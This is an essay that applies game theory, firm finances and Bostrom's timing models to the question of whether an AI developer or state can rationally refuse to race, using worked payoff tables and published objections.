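# Whether refusing to join an AI race can be rational when refusal risks poverty or death

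## What refusing to race means, and what would make it rational

An AI race is a competition between developers, the firms or states that build the most capable AI systems and can choose their own pace. Coming first is worth more than coming second, and each developer can go faster by giving up some safety. Refusing to race means slowing down or stopping without any assurance that the others will. A firm that refuses may lose its income, and a state its independence. Whether refusing can still be rational is a question for game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

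The question has come up in practice at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. The complaints include deals for $500 billion of computing power and a new safety policy that drops earlier unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company has many times given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission.

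Suppose the directors of a firm in roughly that position think the race could end in disaster, and expect their rivals to keep going regardless. If the firm stops, it has to keep paying for computing power while its models go out of date, and it may go bankrupt. Its rivals then build the dangerous systems anyway. If the firm carries on, it survives for now but adds to the danger. This comparison, which seems to strongly favour carrying on, assumes a good deal about what stopping involves, how much danger the firm's exit would remove and how its rivals would react.

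### Ways of holding back

Abstaining means leaving the race with no chance of winning it, whereas pausing means stopping or slowing for a time while keeping the ability to resume. Most of the formal work concerns pausing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from zero (pausing) to one (racing at full speed). A firm that pauses keeps its capability and can restart at any time. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint whose players are states, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) treat a pause as a temporary halt to make development as safe as possible. In their model, a state with a large enough lead can pause and still expect to win. An abstainer cannot win, so a proof that pausing is rational does not show that abstaining is also rational.

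Leaving the race also doesn't keep a developer safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes a version of the game in which a player can opt out and collect a fixed, middling payoff whatever the other player does. In that version, two players who are hurting each other would each do better to opt out. An AI developer who opts out avoids the costs of competing, but would still suffer if a rival's system caused a catastrophe that affected every developer. Pausing doesn't remove all the risk either. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, systems that are already ahead of the state of safety continue to generate risk while every developer pauses.

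Restraint can also be unilateral or conditional. Unilateral restraint means holding back without any agreement that rivals will do the same. Conditional restraint means committing to hold back if, and only as long as, named rivals do too. People often confuse the two. In the blogger Scott Alexander's comic dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), a supporter keeps proposing an enforceable agreement between the United States and China, and an opponent keeps replying that America can't pause alone.

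A pause can also start as unilateral and then become conditional. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause that one company begins alone and ends if the others don't follow. He doesn't think conditional promises are easy to keep, either. A company has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing, and companies tend not to do that.

It also matters whether the player is a firm or a state. Fudenberg and Koh assume firms that maximise profit and care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, though they think the results might extend to the United States and China. The states in Roussel and colleagues' model care about survival, prosperity and rank. Both firms and states can face ruin, a loss after which they can make no further moves, but the employees of a bankrupt firm can look for other work, whereas the citizens of a conquered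 state may have nowhere to go. Firms also have the advantage that a government can bind their competitors. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei now believes that only law can ensure widespread compliance. No higher authority can impose such a law on the United States and China.

### A race in one table

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, modeled a simple arms race as a two-player game. A player loses one unit by building, and a player that builds while the other does not also takes ten units from the other. In the table below, "race" means building, and each cell lists developer A's payoff first and developer B's second.

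| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| **A races** | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome, and it need not be money. A player's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If B holds back, A gets 0 by holding back and 9 by racing. If B races, A gets −10 by holding back and −1 by racing. Racing is A's best response in both cases, which makes it a dominant strategy, and the same is true for B.

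So both developers race, and each ends up with −1. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither can gain by changing only its own choice. A developer that stopped while the other raced would fall from −1 to −10. Both would do better if neither raced, since each would get 0, but then either could gain nine units by racing. Grace acknowledges inventing the numbers. For most purposes, only their order matters.

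The table covers a single round, but real developers face the choice repeatedly. Game theorists add up payoffs over time by discounting later ones, so that a payoff in the next round counts for δ times the same payoff today, where δ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose each developer holds back as long as the other does, and races forever after a first breach. Breaking out then brings 9 once and −1 in every later round, for a total of 9 − δ/(1 − δ). Holding back brings 0, so breaking out is no better than holding back once δ reaches 0.9. Restraint can therefore be rational for a patient developer even when racing is dominant in each round taken singly, provided the rival really will match restraint with restraint and a breach with racing.

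John Nash worked out this strategy in the early 1950s and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also saw that δ can stand for either a player's impatience or the chance of another round. Similarly, Fudenberg and Koh's formula for a firm's total payoff multiplies the profit at time *t* by e^(−rt − Λ), where *r* is the rate at which the firm discounts the future and Λ is the risk of disaster accumulated by then. Danger therefore shrinks future profit in the same way as impatience. If the firm in the opening case expects to be bankrupt within the year, rewards for mutual restraint in later years count for almost nothing.

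### Four games

Game theorists label the four payoffs with letters, and the order of the payoffs determines which kind of game the players face. Each player gets *R*, the reward, if both hold back, and *P*, the punishment, if both race. If only one races, it gets *T*, the temptation, and the other gets *S*, the sucker's payoff. In Grace's table, *R* is 0, *P* is −1, *T* is 9 and *S* is −10.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Best response if the rival holds back | Best response if the rival races | Nash equilibria |
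|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Race | Race | Both race |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Race | Race | Both race |
| Stag hunt | R > T ≥ P > S | Hold back | Race | Both hold back, or both race |
| Harmony | R > T and S > P | Hold back | Hold back | Both hold back |

Grace's arms race is a prisoner's dilemma because racing is dominant (the better choice whatever the other player does), yet both players would prefer that neither raced. In a deadlock, racing is also dominant, but both players prefer racing together to holding back together. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses deadlock payoffs. Each player gets 2 per round if both develop unsafely and 1 if both develop safely. If only one develops unsafely, that player gets 2.4 and the other gets 0.6.

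Once the experiment's designers add the private risk that builds up with unsafe play, both players can do better by staying safe. Two players who are always safe expect 59 points each over the whole game. Two who are always unsafe each expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of escaping that risk, which is less than 59 once the risk passes about 13 per cent. A developer that looks only at the next round can therefore mistake a dilemma for a deadlock, a game in which both players do better by being unsafe.

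The stag hunt is named after a story, told in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, about two hunters who lose sight of each other. Each can wait for the stag as planned or go after a hare alone. Catching the stag takes both of them. Both prefer half a stag to a hare, but a hunter who waits while the other goes after a hare goes hungry. In the strict version, the hare is worth the same whatever the other hunter does. Brian Skyrms's *The Stag Hunt* also allows a looser version, in which the hare is worth more to a hunter with no competition for it. The looser version suits AI better, since it is better to race without a competitor.

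Grace gets Harmony from the same arms race by changing only the danger. She adds a chance that everything is destroyed if anyone builds, in which case everyone loses ten units. At a 50 per cent chance, racing alone is worth −1, racing together is worth −6, and holding back alone is still worth −10. That is a stag hunt, in which each player should copy the other. If destruction is certain, a player whose rival races gets −11 by racing and −10 by holding back, so it has no reason to race even then.

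Another possible payoff order is chicken (T > R > S > P), in which each player wants to do the opposite of the other. It would fit a race where a second racer adds much more to the danger than to its own prospects.

### Three questions that get run together

"Could it be rational to stop?" can mean at least three things.

- Is restraint a best response to a rival that races? This compares *S* with *P*.
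- Is mutual restraint stable, so that nobody gains by breaking out of it? This compares *R* with *T*.
- Is restraint rational given ends other than the player's own survival or profit? This concerns what goes into the payoffs to begin with, and whether payoffs capture everything that matters.

Roussel and colleagues calculate separately how bad a loss of control over AI must be for a state to prefer pausing when its rival also pauses, and how bad it must be for the state to pause while its rival races on. In a stag hunt, restraint is stable if both sides practise it but a mistake if only one does. Showing that stopping alone would be foolish therefore doesn't establish whether a treaty would hold. I think people in this debate make the reverse mistake just as often, by treating a good case for a mutual moratorium as a reason for a single firm to stop now on its own.

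A player's best choice can also depend on whether it is ahead or behind. Roussel and colleagues find cases in which the leader does best to pause while the follower does best to race. By contrast, *pause from behind losing heroically* argues that in a two-player race, under certain conditions, the follower does best to stop and signal credibly that it has stopped, even though the leader carries on.

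Payoffs in game theory can reflect ends beyond a player's own survival and profit. Directors who care about a disaster's victims will assign the disaster a lower payoff than directors who care only about the lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that counted losses to society as their own would find a slower pace easier to sustain. Caring about the world can also be a reason to race. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes a plan that Alexander wants to keep available, in which the more careful companies build dangerous AI as early as they can and use their lead to make it safe before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin objects that in practice this amounts to racing for dominance. Whether he is right depends partly on how large the lead would be and how much safer the companies could make the AI with it.

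Other reasons for refusing are hard to put in a payoff table. Mowshowitz says in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that helping to build something that might kill everyone is wrong in itself, and that anyone who does it needs a very good reason.

### Why the question was live in autumn 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support tools for slowing the whole frontier. It said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei called for a slower pace in an essay on 12 September, and *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed one within nine hours, even if it required sacrifices. The endorsements left open what a company should do if the others did not follow through.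 Alexander attacked the view that companies, employees and countries must "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" whatever their rivals do, and Mowshowitz, Irving and Buterin answered him in November. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander's first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned with safety. On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks.

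### Steps in judging a refusal

Someone who has to judge a particular refusal can work through it in roughly this order:

1. Count what the refusal costs, including the chance of ruin, and separate the cost of abstaining from the cost of a pause.
2. Put estimates in place of *T*, *R*, *P* and *S*, for each developer separately, and see which game they are playing.
3. Estimate how much danger disappears when this one developer withdraws.
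4. Predict how rivals will respond, over several moves as well as the next one.
5. Check those predictions against experiments, and against the record of AI developers that held back and states that gave up weapons.
6. Look for a form of restraint that removes as much danger at a lower cost.
7. If refusing still loses, ask whether some end or duty outside the calculation justifies it anyway.

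## Counting what abstaining costs

In Grace's arms race, a developer that holds back alone gets a payoff of −10, but she made that number up. Replacing it with an estimate requires listing the losses that would follow if a particular developer stopped. Some would fall on the developer, while others, which may take years to arrive, would fall on people who had no say in the decision.

| Cost | Who bears it | When it falls | Can they recover after a pause? |
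|---|---|---|---|
| Lost revenue | The firm's owners and employees | Over months, as its models go out of date | Largely, if customers come back |
| Lost staff and funding | The firm | Within weeks for staff, and for funding when loans and contracts fall due | Partly |
| Subordination to a rival | The state and its citizens | Years later, once the rival can use its lead | Yes, if the state can catch up |
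| Conquest | The state and its citizens | Years later, perhaps suddenly | Probably not |
| Forgone medicine | The sick and the old in every country | From the day the technology would have arrived | Not those who have died |
| Forgone income | Everyone, and the poor most of all | From the same day | Mostly |

An abstainer never resumes, so it can't count on any of the recoveries in the last column.

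### What a firm loses

Anthropic had to publish its finances before it could sell shares to the public, so its costs are easier to estimate than most. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Two business customers provide about a fifth of its revenue, as The New Republic reported in *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026), so losing either would quickly reduce its income. Income depends on how much customers use the models, but many of the infrastructure costs are fixed. As a result, slower growth than expected could leave the company short of cash and at risk of default, which the filing lists as a risk, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* (2026).

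Anthropic's fixed costs are very large. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), quotes a Wall Street Journal estimate of about $450 billion in cloud contracts over seven to ten years, most of which the company can't cancel. He puts its total computing commitments at about $800 billion. At the end of June, it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments.

If revenue fell to nothing and the company paid the $450 billion in equal yearly amounts, it would owe $45 to $64 billion a year. Its money would last two to three years, not counting salaries and other costs. It might run out sooner, because one supplier alone, SpaceXAI, expects about $3.1 billion a month once all its capacity is running. But revenue wouldn't fall to nothing in a short pause, since customers could keep using the existing models. A six-week delay to one training run would not come close to ruining the company.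 Abstaining permanently probably would ruin it, unless it found another business. It could resell some of its computing power, but the most likely buyers are its rivals.

A firm that spends more than it earns has less time before it runs out of money. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, puts OpenAI's 2025 operating loss at $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, based on leaked accounts. Such a firm depends on continued funding from investors, who are paying for growth. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026) that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI.

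Anthropic's founders jointly control a share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside shareholders couldn't simply vote to end a pause. They could still sell their shares, and new lenders could stay away. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) lists the loss of key employees among the risks the company disclosed. A firm that pauses may lose its best researchers to a competitor before it resumes.

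### What a state loses

A state that stops may lose income, but the larger fear is that it will have to live on a rival's terms. A subordinate state keeps its government and territory, but a rival can dictate its trade, its arms or its access to AI. It can still look for allies, copy the technology and restart its own programme, whereas a conquered state can no longer decide anything for itself. Anyone estimating what a state would lose by abstaining therefore needs separate probabilities for subordination and conquest.

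A state that abstains faces less immediate losses than a firm does. A rival has to build the technology, turn it into military or economic power before others catch up, and then choose to use that power for coercion. The abstaining state can make each of these steps less likely or less damaging, for instance by keeping its alliances and its nuclear weapons. Financial records don't show how likely these steps are, and the history of states that gave up weapons is only a rough guide.

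A state that races may still lose and end up subordinate or conquered, so only the increase in that chance counts against abstaining. If the chance of conquest is 20 per cent when a state races and 25 per cent when it abstains, abstaining adds five percentage points. A state far behind may give up very little by leaving the race, as may a firm that was already heading for bankruptcy.

### Why ruin differs from an ordinary loss

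A firm that gives up six months' profit and then carries on as before has suffered an ordinary loss, which a patient firm can accept in return for something better later. A bankrupt firm collects no later profits, however patient its directors were. Patience makes ruin worse, because a patient player puts a higher value on the future years it would lose.

Suppose each month of a pause brings a 5 per cent chance of ruin. The firm survives *n* months with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.74 for six months and 0.54 for twelve. If the firm's future is worth nothing after ruin, a six-month pause must make the future of a surviving firm at least 36 per cent more valuable to break even (1 divided by 0.735), and a twelve-month pause at least 85 per cent.

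Suppose racing also brings a 30 per cent chance of a shared catastrophe, a disaster caused by one developer's AI that harms every developer, including those that abstain. The firm then survives with probability 0.70 if it races. A six-month pause would raise that to 0.74 if it removed the whole danger, which one firm's pause is unlikely to do. A twelve-month pause would lower it to 0.54 at best. A firm that cares only about its own survival therefore has little reason to consider the shorter pause and no reason to consider the longer one.

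A firm with money in the bank probably doesn't face a constant 5 per cent chance of ruin. The chance should be close to zero while the money lasts and then rise steeply, so a short pause is safer than the formula implies and a very long one more dangerous. The comparison also treats bankruptcy and catastrophe as equally bad. Directors who also count the catastrophe's victims could accept a much higher chance of losing the firm.

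### Bostrom's case that delay costs lives

Delay harms individuals as well as firms and states. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to work out how long it would be worth waiting for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, if waiting made it safer. He compares the choice to that of a heart patient who is considering an operation that may kill them, but who will die of the disease otherwise. Some writers had instead compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette.

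He takes a person-affecting standpoint, counting only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal standpoint would also include generations that might come later, and he leaves that for future work. He also sets aside more exotic matters, such as the moral status of digital minds.

His simplest model is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left, roughly the gap between a world life expectancy of 73 and a median age a little over 30. If the launch went well, Bostrom supposes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of death at about 0.07 per cent, the rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. Someone with that chance of dying each year would live about 1/0.0007, or 1,400, more years on average. Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once.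 Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

This figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average person's remaining 40, the limit would fall to 33 per cent. If it also made each year twice as good, the limit would rise to 67 per cent.

The later models add the option of waiting while safety work brings the risk down. Call the yearly death rate *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one, and let *k* be the rate at which the risk shrinks. From Bostrom's assumptions it follows that waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk has fallen to

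(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*).

With *m*₀ at 1/40, *m*₁ at 1/1,400 and safety work that removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, the threshold is about 19 per cent. The risk takes about eight months to fall to that level if it starts at 20 per cent, and more than nine years if it starts at 50 per cent. Without safety progress, the threshold goes back to 97 per cent, because waiting would not reduce the risk.

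Bostrom then changes the value he assigns to a year of life. The table gives his best waiting times when safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year. Each column keeps the changes from the columns before it.

| Risk if launched now | Basic model | Future years discounted at 3% a year | Life after launch twice as good | Extra years worth less as life gets longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
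| 5% | None | None | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting makes waiting more attractive in this table because most of the benefit of a successful launch lies centuries ahead, while the people who might die in a failed launch would lose years that start now. Discounting matters most when safety work makes no progress. In that case, at a 50 per cent risk, it changes the best choice from launching immediately to never launching.

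In the more detailed models, Bostrom assumes that safety work speeds up once researchers can directly test artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do more or less any intellectual work. In one scenario, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for the first three or four months, 25 per cent for the next year and 5 per cent for the five years after that. The best pause is about four months if the risk starts at 5 per cent, 1.3 years if it starts at 20 per cent and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 per cent. When developers can also choose how fast they reach AGI, it is often best to get there sooner and then pause. When they can run safety tests, the best plan is a rule for launching or waiting based on the results.

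Bostrom's phrase for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly to AGI and then be ready to pause briefly before full deployment. He also warns that a pause can backfire, for example by coming too early or moving the work to less scrupulous developers. He thinks a leading developer avoids many of these problems if it uses its lead for extra precautions. That kind of pause needs no new regulator, and it ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the leader is only a few months ahead, which limits how long such a pause could last.

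### Objections and replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, although Bostrom's own earlier work helped make the case for caring about the far future. He also objects that the models measure people's well-being rather than what they want. He suspects most people would be appalled to hear that a long enough life could be worth even a 1 per cent chance of everyone's death. Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launched superintelligence, and he points out that Bostrom never mentions consent.

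Häggström's most striking example is that some of the results favour launching immediately at a 95 per cent risk. The basic timing model does give that result, but only if safety work makes no progress. With a 3 per cent discount rate, the best choice in the same case is never to launch. The example is a fair criticism of the paper's simplest assumptions, but it does not summarise the paper well.

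Readers of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised similar objections, and Bostrom answered many of them there. Jan Kulveit objected that the surgery analogy leaves out the patient's wishes and hands the decision to a social planner. Bostrom replied that analysing an operation can help a patient decide without taking the decision away. He also thinks people's concern for their grandchildren favours waiting and their concern for elderly parents favours haste, so the two may roughly cancel out.

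Oliver Habryka criticized the person-affecting standpoint itself. If earlier generations had reasoned this way, he argued, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct. He also complained that Bostrom states his conclusions without repeating that they hold only from this standpoint. Bostrom said he wasn't claiming the standpoint was correct. He sees it as one part of a more complicated moral view, and he thinks governments behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live.

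In a footnote, Bostrom allows *x* to stand for the share of humanity that a launch would kill. One reader objected that the simple model would then justify killing 97 per cent of people so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that the model shows only when average life expectancy goes up, and that he never meant to call such a risk acceptable. He added that people may have reasons to treat a deadly lottery differently from risky technological progress. These replies are reasonable, but in making them he concedes that the 97 per cent figure can't settle whether to launch.

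Another reader tested how much the best delay before launch depends on ignoring future people, and found that even modest concern for them makes it much longer. Suppose people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a 20 per cent initial risk and 10 per cent safety progress a year, the best delay rises from eight months to 11 years. The risk at launch falls from about 19 per cent to about 6 per cent, and people would still expect to live about 1,000 years.

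*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the focus on people alive now. It argues that nobody can reliably predict the long-term effects of AI policy, so it would be wrong to impose large and certain harms today for speculative benefits later. Habryka's answer to this kind of argument is that extinction is an exception, because a country with no people left has no future to be uncertain about. I find that convincing where a delay would reduce the risk of extinction, but the post has a point about policies whose effect on that risk is unknown.

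Several readers also asked why Bostrom gave so little space to other ways of extending life, such as better medicine without superintelligence or brain preservation. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would justify a longer wait. He models a case where ordinary death rates fall sharply before launch, but he doesn't estimate how likely that is.

### Can one abstainer be responsible for these deaths?

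Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 5.2 million a month, or 62 million a year. But his models are about when the technology arrives for everyone, and one developer's exit may not change that date. The figure therefore doesn't by itself show that a developer who stops is letting millions die.

Let *d* be the number of months by which the exit delays the technology for the whole world. Let *s* be the share of deaths that the technology would have prevented, and *p* the chance that its launch ends in catastrophe. The deaths due to the delay are then

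*d* × 5.2 million × *s* × (1 − *p*).

If rivals reach the same point on the same day they would have anyway, *d* is zero and so is the number of deaths, but the exit also hasn't given anyone extra time to make AI safe.

Leaving the race can delay medicine or give safety researchers more time only to the extent that it slows AI development. People who favour racing often say that stopping alone is futile because rivals will carry on, and also that it would deny millions of people life-saving medicine. But the less an exit slows development, the fewer deaths it can cause. Equally, anyone who says that an exit would give safety researchers an extra year has to accept that it may also delay medicine by a year.

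We can estimate the effect of a month of real delay using assumptions that deliberately favour haste. The technology prevents every death, including accidental ones, from the day it arrives, so *s* is 1. The risk that it kills everyone starts at 20 per cent, safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, and the world has 8.2 billion people.

| Real delay for the whole world | Deaths the technology would have prevented | Expected deaths avoided by a safer launch |
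|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One day | 140,000 | 470,000 |
| One week | 950,000 | 3.3 million |
| One month | 4.1 million | 14 million |

A month's delay lowers the risk by only about 0.17 percentage points, but 0.17 per cent of 8.2 billion people is about 14 million. If the starting risk is about 7 per cent, the two columns are equal, and below that a month's delay loses more lives than it saves. If the technology could prevent only half of all deaths, the figures in the middle column would be halved. Slower safety progress would reduce the figures in the last column.

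These figures also show that Bostrom's basic model overstates deaths during a delay of months or a few years by more than a factor of three. The model gives everyone a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which would mean about 205 million deaths a year in a population of 8.2 billion. The actual number is 62 million. An average of 40 remaining years is reasonable, but most people alive today are young enough that their risk of dying this year is low.

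Using the actual death rate in the same formula lowers the threshold for launching from about 19 per cent to about 6. Safety work would take roughly ten years to bring a 20 per cent risk down to that threshold, compared with eight months in Bostrom's table. Ten years is only an approximation, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. Bostrom's case for a short pause is still much weaker than the table suggests, even from his own person-affecting standpoint.

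A longer delay means more deaths and more time for safety work, but the ratio between them isn't fixed. A month spent testing a finished system may improve safety much more than a month's delay at an earlier stage. Developers could also hold back the most dangerous general systems while continuing to build specialised ones for medicine. A developer's exit might change the danger without changing when advanced AI arrives, either by easing the pressure on the others to hurry or by removing the most careful developer from the race.

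In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, one supporter of faster development argued that a government that forcibly prevents a cure is harming patients, and he contrasted this with someone who merely declines to contribute to medical progress. A developer who abstains is only declining to contribute, so even on this supporter's view it is less to blame than a government that stops everyone.

How much delay an exit causes depends partly on who leaves. If a leader with a three-month advantage quits, it might delay the technology by up to three months, until a competitor catches up. A follower's exit might cause no delay, so the follower couldn't be blamed for deaths from delay or claim to have gained time for safety. It would still lose its revenue and staff, and perhaps go bankrupt. If the follower were a state, its citizens could lose their independence.

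## Working out which game the developers are playing

A developer that stops racing risks bankruptcy or subordination, but one that continues also takes risks, some of which come from its rivals. Judging a refusal means comparing these risks on a common scale, and economists, philosophers and policy analysts have built small models of the AI race to do this. In some models the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is best whatever the rival does, and in others it is a stag hunt, in which each side does best to copy the other. Much of the disagreement is about what happens if both sides hold back, and about what each side can expect the other to do.

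### A race described by four numbers

One of the simplest models comes from RAND, an American policy research organisation. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, imagine two countries that choose once, at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. Each can develop AGI at its ordinary pace or speed up by taking less care over the risks. Exactly one of them will get there first. Four numbers describe the race:

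- *A* is the value of coming first.
- *B* is the value of coming second, including whatever a country gains by adopting the winner's technology.
- *x* is the chance that the slower country wins when the other one speeds up. It lies between 0 and 0.5.
- *c* is a shared cost that both countries pay if either speeds up. It covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

A country's expected payoff is the average of what it gets by coming first and by coming second, weighted by the chance of each. Two countries that make the same choice are equally likely to come first. In the table, "holding back" means developing at the ordinary pace and "racing" means speeding up. The last two columns use *A* = 100, *B* = 40 and *x* = 0.3.

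| What the country does | Expected payoff | If *c* = 6 | If *c* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back, and so does its rival | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | 70 | 70 |
| Holds back alone | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* | 52 | 38 |
| Races alone | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 76 | 62 |
| Races, and so does its rival | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* | 64 | 50 |

If its rival holds back, a country gains by racing when

(1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* > 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*,

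which simplifies to

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left-hand side is the racer's extra chance of winning multiplied by the extra value of winning. Here it is 0.2 × 60, or 12. When *c* is 6, racing alone brings 76 and mutual restraint brings 70, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is 20, racing alone brings only 62, so neither country wants to race if the other holds back. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and it has the payoffs of a stag hunt.

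If the rival races, a country does better by racing too. It gets 64 instead of 52 when *c* is 6, and 50 instead of 38 when *c* is 20. The difference is 12 each time because the country bears *c* whether or not it joins in. In this model, a larger *c* can make a treaty stable, but no value of *c* makes holding back the best response to a rival that races.

This result depends on two racers being no more dangerous than one, an assumption Abraham and colleagues list among the model's limitations. In the example, if a second racer added more than 12 to the shared cost, a country facing a racer would do better to hold back. Holding back would also be better if the slower country were more likely to win, perhaps because a hasty rival had an accident and faced a public backlash, or if second place were worth more than first because a latecomer could copy the winner cheaply. Abraham and colleagues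 consider this last possibility plausible but leave it out of the model.

In this model, a country that holds back stays in the race, and if it holds back alone it still has a 30 per cent chance of coming first. If it left the race altogether, *x* would be zero, and its payoff against a racer would fall from 52 to 34 in the less dangerous case and from 38 to 20 in the more dangerous one.

### How the estimates change the game

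The shared cost, *c*, is an expected cost, which is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the loss it would cause. A 6 per cent chance of losing 100 and a 1 per cent chance of losing 600 both make *c* equal to 6. People who disagree about how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be may therefore still agree about which game the developers are playing.

The other three numbers matter as much as *c* does. The threshold falls from 12 to 6 if speeding up helps less and the slower country wins 40 per cent of the time, and rises to 24 if the slower country wins only 10 per cent. Raising the value of second place from 40 to 80 lowers the threshold to 4, which would turn the less dangerous version of the race into a stag hunt even though the danger from AI stayed the same.

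The two countries may also be playing different games. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that the United States concentrates on building frontier models while China may care more about spreading and using them. Suppose *c* is 6, and coming second is worth 90 to one country and 40 to the other. The country that values second place at 90 has a threshold of 2, so it will hold back if its rival does. The other still has a threshold of 12 and will race whatever its rival does. Both end up racing, and a promise of restraint from the country with the lower threshold wouldn't change that. Negotiators would have to change what the other country stands to gain from racing.

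Some models make racing the dominant strategy by leaving out the danger. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own capability minus ψ times its rival's. A country that pauses for safety while its rival races becomes less secure by this measure, so it races. The formula has no term for a catastrophe, which is like setting *c* to zero. Even on this measure, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only if ψ is greater than 1, meaning that a rival's gain reduces a country's security more than an equal gain of its own increases it. If ψ is less than 1, both countries are more secure by this measure when both race than when both pause, and the game is a deadlock.

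The answer also depends on which actions a model includes. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other.

### When the chance of doom makes restraint stable

In the model from Abraham and colleagues, someone develops AGI even if both countries hold back. A treaty that actually stopped development would have a different result, since nobody would build the system at all. To model that, let the payoff be 0 if neither side builds. Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the (negative) value of doom, and *p* the chance that the winner's system destroys everyone. Building alone is then worth

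(1 − *p*)*W* − *p*|*D*|.

The expected payoff from building alone is below 0 when *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + |*D*|). Above that threshold, neither side wants to build if the other won't, and the game is a stag hunt. The threshold is 50 per cent if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent if doom is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. In Grace's arms race, winning alone was worth 9 and destruction −11, which puts the threshold at 45 per cent, so a 50 per cent chance of destruction was enough to turn her game into a stag hunt.

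People often justify racing by saying how terrible it would be for the other side to win. Yet the value of losing the race doesn't appear in the threshold, because the comparison is between building alone and nobody building. A state that dreads coming second has no more reason to break a treaty that its rival is keeping. It does need to be surer that the rival is keeping it. Suppose winning is worth 1, doom is worth −9, and the chance of doom is 20 per cent. If losing is worth −1, a state should hold back once it thinks its rival is at least 44 per cent likely to do the same. If losing is worth −5, it needs to be 71 per cent sure. (Both figures assume that two builders have equal chances of winning.)

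When a rival is certain to build, this model leads to the same conclusion as the previous one. Joining in raises a state's chance of winning from zero to a half and doesn't change the chance of doom, so the state does better by joining in unless doom is certain.

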